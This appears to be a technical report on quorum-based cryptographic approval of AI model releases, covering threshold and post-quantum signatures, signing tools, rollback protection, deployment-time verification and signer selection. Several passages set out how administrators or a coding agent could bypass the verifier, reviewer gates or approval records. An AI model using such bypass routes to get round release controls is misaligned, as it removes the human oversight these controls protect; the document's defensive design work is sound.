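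The difference in size is trivial compared with a model's weights, so the choice depends mainly on accountability. In *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, Boneh and Komlo give the example of a bank where three of five executives must authorise a transfer. If the transfer proves fraudulent, the bank wants to know which three approved it. Boneh and Komlo treat a list of separate signatures as the simplest accountable scheme and note its wide use in Bitcoin. Privacy can also be useful, since a company that splits a web server's key among several machines may not want attackers to learn how many they need to break into.

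An organisation that uses plain threshold signatures can keep a separate log of who took part, as IPTF's custody model does. But anyone who controls the system that writes the log could alter the names, whereas nobody can add a signer to Heron's list of signatures without that signer's key.

Boneh and Komlo designed a scheme in 2022 that hides the signers from the public but not from an investigator. In outline, the signers produce an accountable signature, and a machine called the combiner encrypts it. The combiner attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the encrypted contents are a valid signature without seeing them. A tracer holds the decryption key and can identify the signers if something goes wrong. The design also prevents one group of signers from framing another.

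Later work criticised this scheme for requiring too much trust in the people who run it. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* objects that nothing restrains the tracer, and proposes that witnesses take part in any tracing. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) objects to the scheme's central structure and to its assumption that the combiner and the tracer are honest.

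A plain list of signatures fits a model release best. A company has few signers and makes few releases, and it writes the software that checks the signatures, so combining them into one would help little. A list also records who approved what, which is very useful. In the dispute over which GPT-4 enhancements the Deployment Safety Board had approved, a single group signature would have settled whether the board approved a given version, but not which members had agreed.

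A list also makes it easy to require a particular signer. The company can require one of the three signatures to come from the head of safety. Shamir's method can enforce the same rule by giving some people more shares than others, but an auditor could not read the rule from the public key. With a threshold of five shares, the head of safety could hold three shares, and four colleagues could hold one each. The head would need two colleagues, and the four colleagues could not reach five without the head.

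The main argument against a list is that a stolen key remains useful until the company replaces it, while refreshing can make a stolen share worthless even if nobody notices the theft. With only five signers, though, the company can issue new keys every few months. Showing who signed may also expose signers to outside pressure. To avoid that, the company could keep the list internal and publish one company signature, or use Boneh and Komlo's scheme if outsiders need proof that a quorum approved.

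Key shares suit a different kind of gate, in which approval decrypts the weights, because a signature cannot decrypt anything. Model locking, for example, is a proposal to keep weights encrypted until a third party releases the key. That party could split the key among several officials so that none of them could unlock the model alone.

### Preparing for quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could derive Ed25519 private keys from their public keys and forge approvals from every signer. FROST has the same weakness. According to Brandão and Peralta, NIST, the US standards agency, plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signatures by 2035. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) notes that a June 2026 executive order sets an earlier deadline, the end of 2031, for the US government's high-value and high-impact systems.

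A list of separate signatures can be made resistant to quantum attack without any new cryptography. NIST has standardised ML-DSA, which relies on hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions. Heron's signers could switch one at a time. A quantum attacker could forge a full quorum until only two of the five keys were of the old type, and would then need at least one genuine signature. Three ML-DSA signatures take up roughly 10 kilobytes, which is negligible.

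Threshold versions of ML-DSA are much harder to build. An ML-DSA signer generates a candidate signature, tests it, and discards it if it would reveal something about the key. The signer needs about four or five attempts on average. In a threshold version, the people who hold shares of the key have to run this test together without exposing the candidates that fail.

The numbers in an ML-DSA signature must also stay small, but Shamir's weights can be large. One earlier approach hid the weights under random noise. According to *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), this increased signatures to about 17 kilobytes, five times the normal size, and broke compatibility with the standard. The paper also reports that, for quorums of 9 to 32 signers, no earlier scheme combined normal signature size, compatibility and a practical success rate. A release quorum would rarely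 be that large.

*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) presents a threshold scheme whose signatures any unmodified ML-DSA verifier accepts. One version uses secure hardware and needs one round. The other distributes all the work among the signers, most of whom must be honest, and needs two rounds once signing begins. Kao and Chang also prove that if a compatible scheme reveals the sum of the signers' nonces, an attacker can recover the key after about a billion signatures. That could matter for a busy web server, but a company that signed 100 releases a day would take more than 29,000 years to produce that many.

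None of these schemes is a NIST standard. In January 2026 NIST invited researchers to submit threshold schemes for public study. Its page lists 60 preview proposals, including FROST and three versions of threshold ML-DSA called Mithril, Quorus and TALUS. NIST planned an initial report for around 2027 to inform later recommendations. Brandão and Peralta do not expect anyone to find an efficient general threshold scheme for NIST's existing hash-based signatures.

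Porechna's design, from July 2026, avoids the problem by leaving the signatures alone. Each member signs with an ordinary scheme such as ML-DSA or SLH-DSA, and the quorum also produces a threshold seal. The seal is the number

σ = k₁x + k₂

where x is a hash tied to the operation, and k₁ and k₂ are secrets that the members hold in Shamir shares. Each approving member computes one point towards the seal and reveals the shares behind it. The verifier checks the signatures, compares the revealed shares with commitments made during setup, and interpolates the seal. Because approval reveals shares, each pair of secrets serves for one operation only, and the members prepare a batch in advance.

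This addresses the list's weakness against stolen keys. An attacker who stole three of Heron's signing keys would satisfy a program that counts signatures, but could not produce the seal without the shares. Porechna acknowledges that if those three members had already revealed their shares for an operation that never went through, the attacker could reuse them. The shares would also add little protection if members kept them on the same laptop as their signing keys.

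The seal requires custom verification software and a reliable record of which secrets the group has used. Porechna has published demonstration code, which uses quantum-vulnerable signatures as stand-ins. A list of ML-DSA signatures would give Heron the quorum and a record of who approved, using standard parts. The company could add a seal later if it became concerned that someone might steal three signing keys at once.

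## How can a deployment system refuse a model that lacks the signatures?

The servers that run a model have to check the signatures when they load the weights. If the check happens only earlier in the process, anyone who can copy files to those servers can bypass it. Software companies already protect ordinary program updates with most of the necessary technology, and since 2025 they have had tools for signing models.

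### One release from start to finish

Suppose Heron has been through its period of internal use and the company now wants to offer it to the public.

1. An engineer runs a program that hashes every file the public service will load. These include the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads), the system prompt and the filter settings. The program writes the hashes into a file list, and the hash of that list identifies this exact combination of files.
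2. The evaluation team tests Heron with those files. It then signs an attestation that names the tests, gives the results and includes the hash of the file list. The team responsible for the filters does the same for its own tests.
3. The engineer completes the manifest by adding the hashes of the attestations, a destination ("public service"), a version number (42) and an expiry date.
4. The signers read the test reports and a summary of what has changed since version 41. Three of the five sign the manifest, each with their own key.
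5. In the production environment, a program called the verifier checks the manifest against the company's policy. If it passes, the servers fetch the files, hash them again and load the weights.

The servers hash the files again because files can change after a check. If the servers loaded the files from storage an hour after the verifier approved them, an attacker could swap the weights in between.

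The policy can be short enough for every signer to read:

```
Load a model in PUBLIC SERVICE only if:
  1. its files match the manifest, with none missing or added
  2. the manifest gives "public service" as the destination
  3. the version number is no lower than the last one accepted
  4. the manifest has not expired
  5. the evaluation team and the filter team have each signed
     a "passed" attestation for these exact files
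  6. at least 3 of the 5 listed signers have signed the manifest
Otherwise, refuse the model, keep the current one running
and alert the security team.
```

Because the verifier refuses by default, a missing attestation has the same effect as a failed test.

### What the signatures have to cover

Anyone who can change something outside the manifest can change the release after the signers have approved it. Each item that the manifest leaves out creates a different problem:

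| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Someone swaps in another checkpoint, perhaps one that nobody has tested |
| System prompt | An employee changes the model's behaviour without touching the weights, as happened with Grok |
| Safeguard settings | The approved model runs with its filters weakened or switched off |
| Evaluation report | The signers rely on results from a different checkpoint, and nobody can later prove which results they saw |
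| Destination | Someone uses an approval for internal testing to launch the model publicly |
| Expiry date | An approval remains usable years later, when people have found new ways to misuse the model |

Signers can't judge weights by reading them, as they can a system prompt, so they depend on the evaluators' attestations for evidence of how the weights behave. Google (2025) calls a model an "uninspectable collection of weights" and recommends cryptographic signing so that users can detect tampering.

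Compression can break the link between those attestations and the released weights. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run but changes its files and their hashes. An internet draft by Sharif, an individual proposal and not a standard, cites research in which attackers planted malicious changes in compressed models. They succeeded 88.7% of the time, and the models still passed standard security checks. Heron's engineers should compress the model before evaluation, so that the evaluators test the files users will get.

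Parts of a system prompt, such as the date or the user's name, may also change with every conversation. The manifest can't contain a hash of text that doesn't exist yet, so it has to cover the template and the code that fills it in.

### What the model-signing tools provide

A standard format for the file list already exists, published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signed list of hashes that can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets together. One signature covers the whole list, because separate signatures on each file would let someone combine new weights with an old configuration file. Heron's destination and expiry date would fit in the section reserved for extra information, but the paper lists support for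 that section as still to come.

The software for signing models comes from Sigstore, an open-source project. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates it on one of IBM's Granite models. After signing the model, the user deletes the model's configuration file and reruns the check, which fails with a signature mismatch. The software places the hashes in an in-toto statement, a common format for signed claims about software. Heron's evaluators could use the same format for their attestations.

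The tools do not count signatures towards a quorum, however. Sigstore stores each signature in a file called a bundle. Sigstore's *package v1* requires a signed statement in a bundle to have exactly one signature, and requires verifiers to reject any other number. According to Sigstore, this rule keeps verification simple, and a bundle has room for only one set of the information needed to check a signature. Heron's three signers would therefore produce three bundles, and the company would have to write code to confirm that the bundles cover the same manifest and come from three different people on the list.

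Signers can also use Sigstore without looking after a key. They log in with an ordinary account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this as the default. The signature goes into a public log, so a company can notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name, but the log doesn't prevent the signing. Relying on ordinary accounts is also risky for a quorum, because whoever administers the company's accounts might be able to log in as three different signers.

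A safer choice is to keep each signer's key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses the key only under set rules. The signing software supports PKCS #11, a standard way for programs to communicate with such devices. Its package, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labelled alpha, an early stage of development.

### Stopping the reuse of old approvals

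A digital signature stays valid until someone makes the verifier reject it. If OpenAI had required signatures for the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, they would still have passed a simple check after the company withdrew that version, and anyone who presented the old manifest could have put it back into service. Reusing an old approval is called a replay, and making a system return to an outdated version is called a rollback attack.

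The Update Framework, or TUF, is a specification that protects software updates against both. Work on it began in 2009, after researchers found security flaws in the popular Linux programs that install software. TUF divides authority among four main roles, and each role can require signatures from several keys. Heron's company could use them like this:

- **Root** lists the public keys and the required number of signatures for every role. Its own keys stay offline.
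- **Targets** approves files. Heron's five signers would hold these keys, and any three could approve a manifest.
- **Snapshot** lists the current version of every manifest, which stops an attacker from combining manifests that were never current at the same time.
- **Timestamp** is an automated process that regularly signs a statement of which snapshot is the latest.

The timestamp key has to stay on a connected machine, where it is easier to steal. A thief could use it to hide updates for a while, but could not approve a model with it.

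TUF's version numbers prevent rollback. Once a server has accepted manifest 42, it rejects manifest 41 even though all three signatures on 41 are valid. Expiry dates guard against what The Update Framework's *Security* calls an indefinite freeze attack, in which an attacker who controls the network keeps sending a server the same old files. The server would then never receive notice that the company had withdrawn a model. With TUF, the timestamp soon expires and the server detects the problem. A newly built server depends on the timestamp even more, because it has no record of having accepted version 42.

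Expiry can also cause outages. If the timestamp process breaks down, a strict system may be unable to start new servers even without an attack. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular timestamps "by far the most controversial part of TUF", because they address a fairly narrow threat. TUF lets the company that uses it decide how to respond to an expired timestamp, so Heron's company could keep existing servers running and block only new promotions.

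An expiry date on the manifest doesn't help if a serious fault appears the day after approval. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes signed certificates that state where an AI system may operate and can be revoked before they expire. Heron's signers could do something similar by signing a new manifest without the faulty model.

The company may also need to return to an older version quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Under TUF, it can sign manifest 43 with the files from version 41, so the version number still goes up, but it would need to find three signers during an emergency. Instead, it could list version 41 as a fallback in manifest 42 and give one on-call engineer permission, until a set date, to restore it. This is safer than a general emergency override because the engineer can only return to a model that the signers have already approved.

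TUF can also speed up small changes. The targets role can give another group authority over particular files, so Heron's signers could let two people from an on-call team approve changes to the system prompt without giving them authority over the weights.

Replacing a signer means changing the root file, and TUF makes this hard for an administrator to do alone. The new file needs signatures from enough holders of the old root keys and enough holders of the new ones. For example, if the old file requires two signatures and the new one requires three, the new file needs at least two from old keys and three from new keys. The same person can count towards both if their key is on both lists. An attacker who steals enough root keys can rewrite all the other rules, so those keys need at least as much protection as the signers' own.

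### Approvals recorded in a database

The weakest form of enforcement is a database field marked "approved". Many companies keep their trained models and their versions in a catalogue called a registry, such as the one in Amazon's SageMaker. *Governed Model Promotion on SageMaker*, a Barking Iguana blog tutorial researched with the help of a language model, describes a setup in which each new version starts as "pending". One authorised person can change it to "approved" with a single command, and the change triggers a program that deploys the model. Amazon's logs record who made the change and when.

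This creates a useful record, but one person still makes the decision. An administrator who controls permissions could also grant themselves the right to approve. MLflow, an open-source registry, also treats approval as a change of status. A company that runs its own MLflow server also runs the database behind it, so a database administrator could probably edit the status directly.

Another gap in the tutorial's code is that the deployment program checks whether the message it receives includes the word "Approved", but doesn't look up the model's status in the registry. To roll back, an operator sends the program a message containing the older version's name and that word. Unless SageMaker makes a separate check, the operator could deploy a version that nobody had approved by putting its name in the message instead.

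GitHub, where many companies store and release their code, has a similar control. A company can make a deployment wait for approval and list up to six people or teams as reviewers. But according to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, only one of them needs to approve, so this feature cannot enforce Heron's 3-of-5 rule. It may not enforce a two-person rule either, because a listed reviewer can approve a deployment they started themselves unless the company turns on a setting that prevents it. GitHub introduced that setting in October 2023 (*Prevent self-reviews for secure deployments across Actions environments*, 2023).

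By default, GitHub also lets administrators bypass the reviewers. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the administrator clicks "Start all waiting jobs", selects the environments, enters a comment and confirms. A company can disable the bypass, but an administrator who controls the settings could presumably enable it again.

Companies can build a real quorum on GitHub by connecting an outside service that decides whether a deployment may proceed. GitHub describes this feature as a public preview. Heron's company could use it to run a program that verifies and counts the signatures.

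### Checking signatures at deployment

A stronger system ignores the status field and verifies the signatures, because someone who can edit the registry still can't forge approvals from three signers. Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage programs across large groups of machines, supports admission controllers, which inspect each request to start a program and can reject it. Heron's verifier could work as an admission controller. In April 2025, Red Hat mentioned automatic checks on models by admission controllers as a future possibility.

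The administrators of the production machines can still get around the check. They could turn off the verifier, change its policy, replace the list of public keys, or copy the weights to a machine without a verifier.

One way to limit this is to take away the credentials needed to deploy. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposed in June 2026 that AI agents should have to go through a central hub before taking consequential actions such as deploying software. An agent can prepare a deployment, but only the hub can carry it out or give permission for it. The process works as follows:

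1. The agent tells the hub what it wants to do. The hub issues a random identifier for the request and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects signed attestations from independent services. For a software deployment, these are the testing system, the code-review system and a security scanner.
3. Each attestation includes the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse it for another request.
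4. The hub verifies the attestations and applies a fixed policy. It then allows or refuses the action and records the decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

Salfeld-Nebgen's sample policy requires the tests to pass and cover at least 80% of the code. It also requires two approvals from reviewers, no unresolved comments and no serious known vulnerabilities. The same approach would work for a request from a human engineer. Heron's company could also add the hub's identifier to the manifest, so that each set of signatures authorised only one promotion.

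The sample policy has a weakness as a two-person rule, though. The hub receives one signed message from the code-review system with the number of people who approved, rather than a signature from each reviewer. Anyone who controlled that system could report two approvals that never happened. For a model release, the hub should check each signer's own signature.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub can verify who signed a statement but not whether it is true. The facts may also change between the check and the action, although short expiry times reduce this risk. Whoever runs the hub would also have considerable power, because the hub controls the credentials. Outsiders could use the log to find a deployment that lacked evidence, but perhaps only after the release. Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof of concept, not a system that a company has tested on major releases.

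### Keeping the weights locked until approval

The strongest option is to encrypt the weights and keep the decryption key in an HSM. An administrator who bypasses the verifier then has only a file they cannot decrypt. The HSM can be set up to check the three signatures itself before it releases the key.

The HSM can also check the software on the machine that requests the decryption key. Some processors can produce a signed report that includes a hash of the software the machine has started. The HSM compares this hash with the one for the approved serving software. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only that machine can read. If an administrator had removed the signature check from the serving software, the hash would be different and the HSM would not release the key.

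GitHub can withhold passwords and keys from a deployment job until a reviewer approves it, so a company could store the model's decryption key there. But a single approval would release the key, and an administrator's bypass probably would too. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers something closer to a quorum for backups. A company can store data in a locked vault and require a team's approval before anyone can restore access to it from a recovery account.

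Encryption has limits of its own:

- Researchers need usable weights while they train and test the model. Anyone who copies them at that stage can run the copy without the key.
- Once a server has decrypted the weights, someone with deep access to the machine may be able to read them from its memory, unless the hardware protects the memory as well.
- If a server keeps the key, the signers can't take back their approval simply by telling the HSM to stop releasing it.
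- An administrator who can change the HSM's rules can remove the signature requirement.

The company can reduce the last risk by requiring a quorum to change those rules. Protecting the weights during development is harder because the researchers who might copy them need access to do their jobs.

### Limiting what administrators can do

AWS has already had to address administrators who could get around a quorum. Its multi-party approval service holds certain operations until enough members of a team approve them. A team has 3 to 20 approvers, at least two of whom must approve, according to AWS. When it extended the service to its system for payment keys, AWS (2026) noted that the rule applies even to people who already have permission to perform the operation.

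However, the people who administered the login system could vote in an approver's name by first resetting the approver's credentials or changing how the approver logged in. In February 2026, AWS began sending a six-digit code to the approver's registered email address before accepting a vote (AWS, 2026). The approver has ten minutes and three attempts to enter it.

This helps only if the administrator can't read the approvers' email, and in many companies the same IT department runs both systems. Heron's signers would be better protected if they held their own keys, since an administrator couldn't sign with those keys by resetting a password. AWS also recommends managing a backup vault's approval team in a separate organisation from the one that owns the vault, so that an administrator of the main organisation doesn't automatically control the approvers.

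Heron's company couldn't buy this service for its releases because the service doesn't cover deploying a model. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists the operations the service covers, which belong to AWS's backup and payment-key services.

The release rules also need protection. If one administrator can change Heron's quorum from three to one, an attacker needs to control only that administrator and one signer. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (2026) describes a safeguard for customers of its data platform, in which a second person must approve protected operations. These can include changing the approval settings and turning off multi-factor authentication. Heron's company should require at least as many signatures to change the release policy as to release a model.

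Someone could also remove the check by editing the verifier's code. SLSA, a software security standard, offers a way to guard against this. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added four levels for how a company manages its source code (SLSA, 2025). The first requires version control, the second a reliable history of changes, and the third technical enforcement of the company's rules. The fourth requires two trusted people to agree to every change to protected code.

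SLSA's *Requirements for producing source* counts the author as one of the two required people, so a change needs only one reviewer besides the author. If the author edits the code after the review, someone has to review the new version. Reviewers must also be able to see clearly what the change would do. These requirements suit the verifier and its policy, which people can read, better than they suit model weights.

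SLSA lets companies exempt trusted automated programs from the two-person requirement, for example to update software libraries. An AI company would have to keep that exemption narrow. If it covered the coding agents that now write much of the company's software, an agent could change the verifier without human review.

Administrators can still change security settings under SLSA, but the system has to record which controls were in force for each version of the code. If someone turns off the two-person rule, the company can't claim continuous protection. An auditor could then examine the code changes made while the rule was off, and the company could stop the servers from using a verifier built from them.

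## How many signers should there be, and who should they be?

The company has to choose the rule that the verifier enforces. Requiring more signatures makes it harder for an attacker to release a model, but it also makes it more likely that a few absences will delay a legitimate release.

### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose each of Heron's signers has a 2% chance of being compromised at the time of a release, meaning that an attacker can get their signature by theft, bribery or threats. Suppose each also has a 10% chance of being unavailable. Both figures are made up, and a real company would have to estimate its own.

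If the signers' chances are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability that at least k of n are compromised:

P = sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here p is 0.02, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. There are 10 ways to choose three signers from five, so the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², or 0.0077%. Adding the chances that four or five are compromised brings the total to 0.0078%.

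The same formula gives the chance that a release is blocked, with p = 0.10 as the chance that any one signer is absent. Three absences block a release under a 3-of-5 rule, while one is enough under a 5-of-5 rule.

| Quorum | Wrongful release | Blocked release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.0005% | 0.27% |
| 5 of 5 | almost zero | 41% |

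Moving from 2 of 3 to 3 of 5 improves both figures. Requiring all five signatures removes a risk that was already tiny, but blocks two releases in five. With that rule, a single lost key would also block every release until someone changed the rule. A society of cryptographers had to rerun its 2025 election because one of three trustees had lost a key. *Secure Multisig Best Practices*, a guide to shared cryptocurrency wallets by engn33r, Piña and colleagues, advises against unanimous quorums for the same reason, and recommends at least three signers and a threshold of 50%. A release rule should require more than half, because under 2 of 4, two signers could approve one checkpoint while the other two approved another.

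The best size also depends on how quickly the group has to act. Optimism, a network that processes transactions for the cryptocurrency system Ethereum, has a security council with emergency powers. A commenter on its forum argued in *Security Council* that 6 of 8 members would be easier to assemble than 9 of 12, since people sleep at different times and have other commitments. If each member is absent 10% of the time, though, the larger council fails to assemble less often (2.6% against 3.8%). But if each is asleep or busy a third of the time, the smaller council is more likely to reach its quorum immediately (47% against 39%). Both chances are too low for an emergency, so either council would need people on call.

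### When signers fail together

The table understates the risk of wrongful releases because real signers are not independent. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a single fault that compromises every signer, such as malware in the signing software they all use. The risk under 3 of 5 is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000078, or about 1.01%, which is 130 times the earlier figure. Under 4 of 7 it is 1.00%, and adding more signers cannot bring it below 1%.

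A much smaller shared risk still matters. If each signer's chance of being compromised stays at 2%, but a tenth of that comes from causes that affect every signer, the 3-of-5 risk is about 0.2%, more than 25 times the figure in the table.

Nuclear engineers have long studied common-cause failure because reactors depend on duplicate safety equipment. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, groups parts that share a manufacturer, maintenance or environment, and treats them as likely to fail together. It also warns that a design defect in digital controls can go undetected in testing and then disable the duplicates at the same time. Five identical signing devices could also share a defect that disables them all at once.

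Heron's signers might share several things:

- If they have one employer, the same commercial pressure to launch affects all of them.
- If they have one manager, that person can threaten all their careers.
- If they use one type of device, a single flaw can expose all their keys.
- If they read one briefing, an error in it misleads everyone, whether a colleague or an AI model wrote it.
- If they all own shares in the company, they may all gain from an early release.

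Devices and briefings are the easiest to vary among signers. The company can buy hardware from different manufacturers, as engn33r and colleagues recommend, and give some signers the raw test results. It can choose signers who report to different managers, but they will all share an employer unless it brings in an outsider. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, written for another Ethereum-based network, points out that even a council member with a verified identity may be acting for someone else.

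### Which signatures count

Suppose three of Heron's five signers are the head of research, the manager who ran the training and a senior researcher, and the other two are the heads of safety and security. The research department can then meet the 3-of-5 rule even if safety and security both refuse. Ronin, a cryptocurrency network that thieves robbed in 2022, had a similar weakness because one company held four of its nine keys.

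The company can fix this by requiring a signature from each function. Each function has a head and a named deputy, who hold separate keys:

```
Approve the manifest only if it has valid signatures from:
  1. research: the head or the named deputy
  2. safety:   the head or the named deputy
  3. security: the head or the named deputy
Do not count the person who ordered the promotion.
```

The deputies keep this rule workable. If only the three heads could sign, one absence would block a release, and on the earlier figures that would happen 27% of the time. With deputies, a release is blocked 3% of the time. If everyone is independent, the risk of a wrongful release is about 0.006%, close to that of the original rule. The new rule is much safer when a whole department can fail together. If each department has a 1% chance of that, the original rule's risk rises above 1%, because research can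 release Heron alone, while the new rule's risk is only about 0.012%. A fault that affects the entire company would still defeat both rules.

US airlines already follow a rule like this. Before a scheduled flight, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground must both sign a release, and each may sign only if both believe the flight is safe, according to *Responsibility for dispatch release* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. A second pilot's signature can't replace the dispatcher's. The dispatcher may let someone else sign for a particular flight but may not hand over the authority to dispatch it. Heron's deputies would need more authority than that substitute signer has, because they have to make the decision when the head is away.

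Requiring a signature from the safety team gives it a veto. A company worried about one stubborn person could replace the veto with a long delay. OpenZeppelin (2024), a security firm, describes an upgrade system in which a proposal can proceed after one day if a security council approves it. If only a second group, the guardians, approves, the proposal waits 30 days, and if neither group approves, it lapses. Heron's company could let the board approve a release without the safety team's signature after a similar wait. That would give the safety team time to persuade the directors, but leadership could still eventually override its objections by waiting.

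Weighted votes, like unequal key shares, can also give safety more influence, but the weights can be misleading. Suppose the head of safety has three votes and two colleagues have two each. If a release needs four votes, any two people can approve it, so the head's extra vote makes no difference. If it needs five, the head has a veto. A rule that requires approval from a named team, such as safety, is easier to check.

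Excluding the person who ordered the promotion prevents self-approval, but two signers could still agree to approve each other's work. NIST suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder, in guidance reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*. Heron's company could do this by having heads and deputies take turns. It should also keep signers away from the records of what they signed. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* quotes NIST's advice that the people who administer access controls should not also administer audits.

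### Fewer signatures to stop a model than to release it

Stopping a model should take fewer signatures than releasing one, because a wrongful release can do lasting harm, while a mistaken withdrawal usually means some hours without service. A mistake at Arbitrum shows why the exact number matters.

Any nine members of a 12-person group could upgrade the Arbitrum network immediately, and any seven could do so after a delay of about two weeks. Nine members were supposed to be able to stop a malicious upgrade backed by seven. But as Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* explains, once seven members backed an upgrade, only five were left to oppose it. In January 2024, 84% of the votes favored raising the lower threshold from seven to nine.

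If k of n people have approved something, the others can stop it only if stopping takes at most n − k signatures. With six people and three approvals, Heron's limit is three signatures.

Requiring only one signature would be fastest, but easier to abuse. In *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, a contributor to a developers' forum objects that a clever attacker could time a pause to hurt a particular party, and would instead require two signatures and keep two signers on call. The earlier figures support requiring two. If any one of Heron's six signers could stop the model, there would be an 11% chance that at least one was compromised and could stop it wrongfully. Requiring two signatures would cut the chance that compromised signers could do so to 0.6%, and the chance that fewer than two signers are available is under 0.01%.

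Cryptocurrency guidance makes a similar distinction. Patka, Arone and colleagues, in *Use Case Specific Requirements*, suggest about 2 of 4 signatures and no delay for an emergency pause. For an upgrade, they suggest at least 7 of 9 signatures and a wait of a week or two, so that people can spot a malicious change before it takes effect.

Optimism allows an even faster stop. Its council can authorise a deputy to pause withdrawals but not to restart them, according to Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements*. An upgrade, by contrast, needs both the council and the Optimism Foundation. Under the design proposed in Optimism's *DeputyPauseModule*, the deputy's key must be able to trigger a pause within 30 minutes of authorisation and must have no other power. Optimism also rehearses pausing withdrawals, and completed a test on a trial network in April 2025.

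A standard Optimism pause ends automatically after three months, and the deputy can't start another until the council resets the mechanism. This prevents a rogue deputy from freezing people's money forever. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* describes a different solution at Scroll, another network, where a minority of the council can lift a pause.

Neither solution suits a model that someone has stopped because it is dangerous. If the stop expired, Heron would return to service before anyone had fixed it, and if a minority could lift the stop, Heron could return without the three functions' approval. The company could instead require all three functions to review the stop within a few days while the approved fallback runs. Heron would stay offline unless they agreed to restore it. The two people who stop Heron should not be able to switch off its filters or install a version that is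 not on the approved list.

### Emergencies and urgent fixes

Some industries let one person break the normal rules in an emergency. Under eCFR's *Flight Operations*, a US airline captain may depart from them as far as safety requires, but must send a written report within 10 days of returning home. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* lets nuclear plant staff depart from the licence if this is immediately needed to protect the public and they see no adequate alternative within the rules. A senior operator or someone with an equivalent licence must approve it first.

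In cryptocurrency, by contrast, Patka and colleagues recommend requiring two more signers than the normal quorum to skip a delay. This is probably because of forced urgency, which engn33r and colleagues describe as one of the main tools attackers use to trick signers. A signer who receives a midnight message demanding an immediate release may not know who sent it, whereas a pilot with a burning engine can see that the emergency is real.

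According to Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, NIST's earlier guidance exempted actions from dual authorisation when people or the environment needed immediate protection. NIST no longer exempts these actions, but it asks organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people in such cases.

For Heron, the number of signers needed in an emergency depends on what the action does. A small group should be able to stop the model quickly, as with shutting down a reactor. But releasing new weights creates a new risk, even when they are meant to fix a fault.

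Suppose a flaw in the live model causes 10 units of harm an hour, and the full quorum takes six hours longer to assemble than two signers. Waiting for the full quorum allows 60 more units of harm. On the earlier figures, letting any two of the six signers approve a release would raise the risk of a wrongful one by about 0.56 percentage points. If a wrongful release would cause 10,000 units of harm, that adds 56 units of expected harm, about the same as waiting. If it would cause 100,000 units, that adds 560, and waiting is clearly better.

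This calculation still makes the shortcut look safer than it is, because an attacker does not have to wait for a real emergency. If two signatures are ever enough to release new weights, two are always enough for an attacker. The override therefore needs limits on what it can do as well as on how often people use it.

The company can usually return to the approved fallback and prepare the fix at a normal pace. That won't work if every earlier version has the same flaw, or if customers depend on something that only the new version can do. In those cases, two signers, including one from safety, could tighten the filters or change the system prompt for 72 hours. If the full quorum had not approved the change by then, the company would have to suspend the affected feature, because restoring the old settings would bring the flaw back.

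Even these small changes can go wrong. The company can test whether a filter blocks more of the known harmful requests, but a new instruction in the system prompt can have unexpected effects, as Anthropic found when it asked Claude Code for shorter answers. New weights should always need a signature from each of the three functions. The company can reduce the delay by keeping one signer from each function on call.

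### Time limits and changes of signer

The company also has to choose when Heron's manifest expires. eCFR's *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules* require a new dispatch when a plane on a US airline's international flight spends more than six hours on the ground at an intermediate airport. Heron's approvals could last longer because a model's risks change more slowly than the weather, but two weeks would probably be safer than a year.

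Old approvals helped thieves take about $280 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency platform, on 1 April 2026 (Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*). According to the security firm BlockSec, the attacker tricked two of the five members of Drift's security council into signing malicious transactions, then held the signatures until the right moment. Approvals on that network normally expire after about 90 seconds, but the attacker used a feature that keeps them valid. Blockaid, which sells protection against such attacks, reports in *$285M Gone* that Drift had changed the council's membership only days before. The new arrangement required two of five signatures and had no delay between approval and action. A delay could have given the other three members a chance to notice.

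Changing the signers can be as dangerous as releasing a model, because whoever appoints them can choose allies. Heron's company could require the board and all three functions to approve a new signer, then notify every current signer and wait a week before the change takes effect. The new signer should not be able to approve any release that was already waiting, because leaders could otherwise replace a signer who refused to approve it.

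A company sometimes has to remove a signer immediately, for example after a theft. It can do this safely if a removal never reduces the number of signatures or functions required. If someone removed both safety signers to get a release through, the release would be blocked until the slower process had appointed a replacement.

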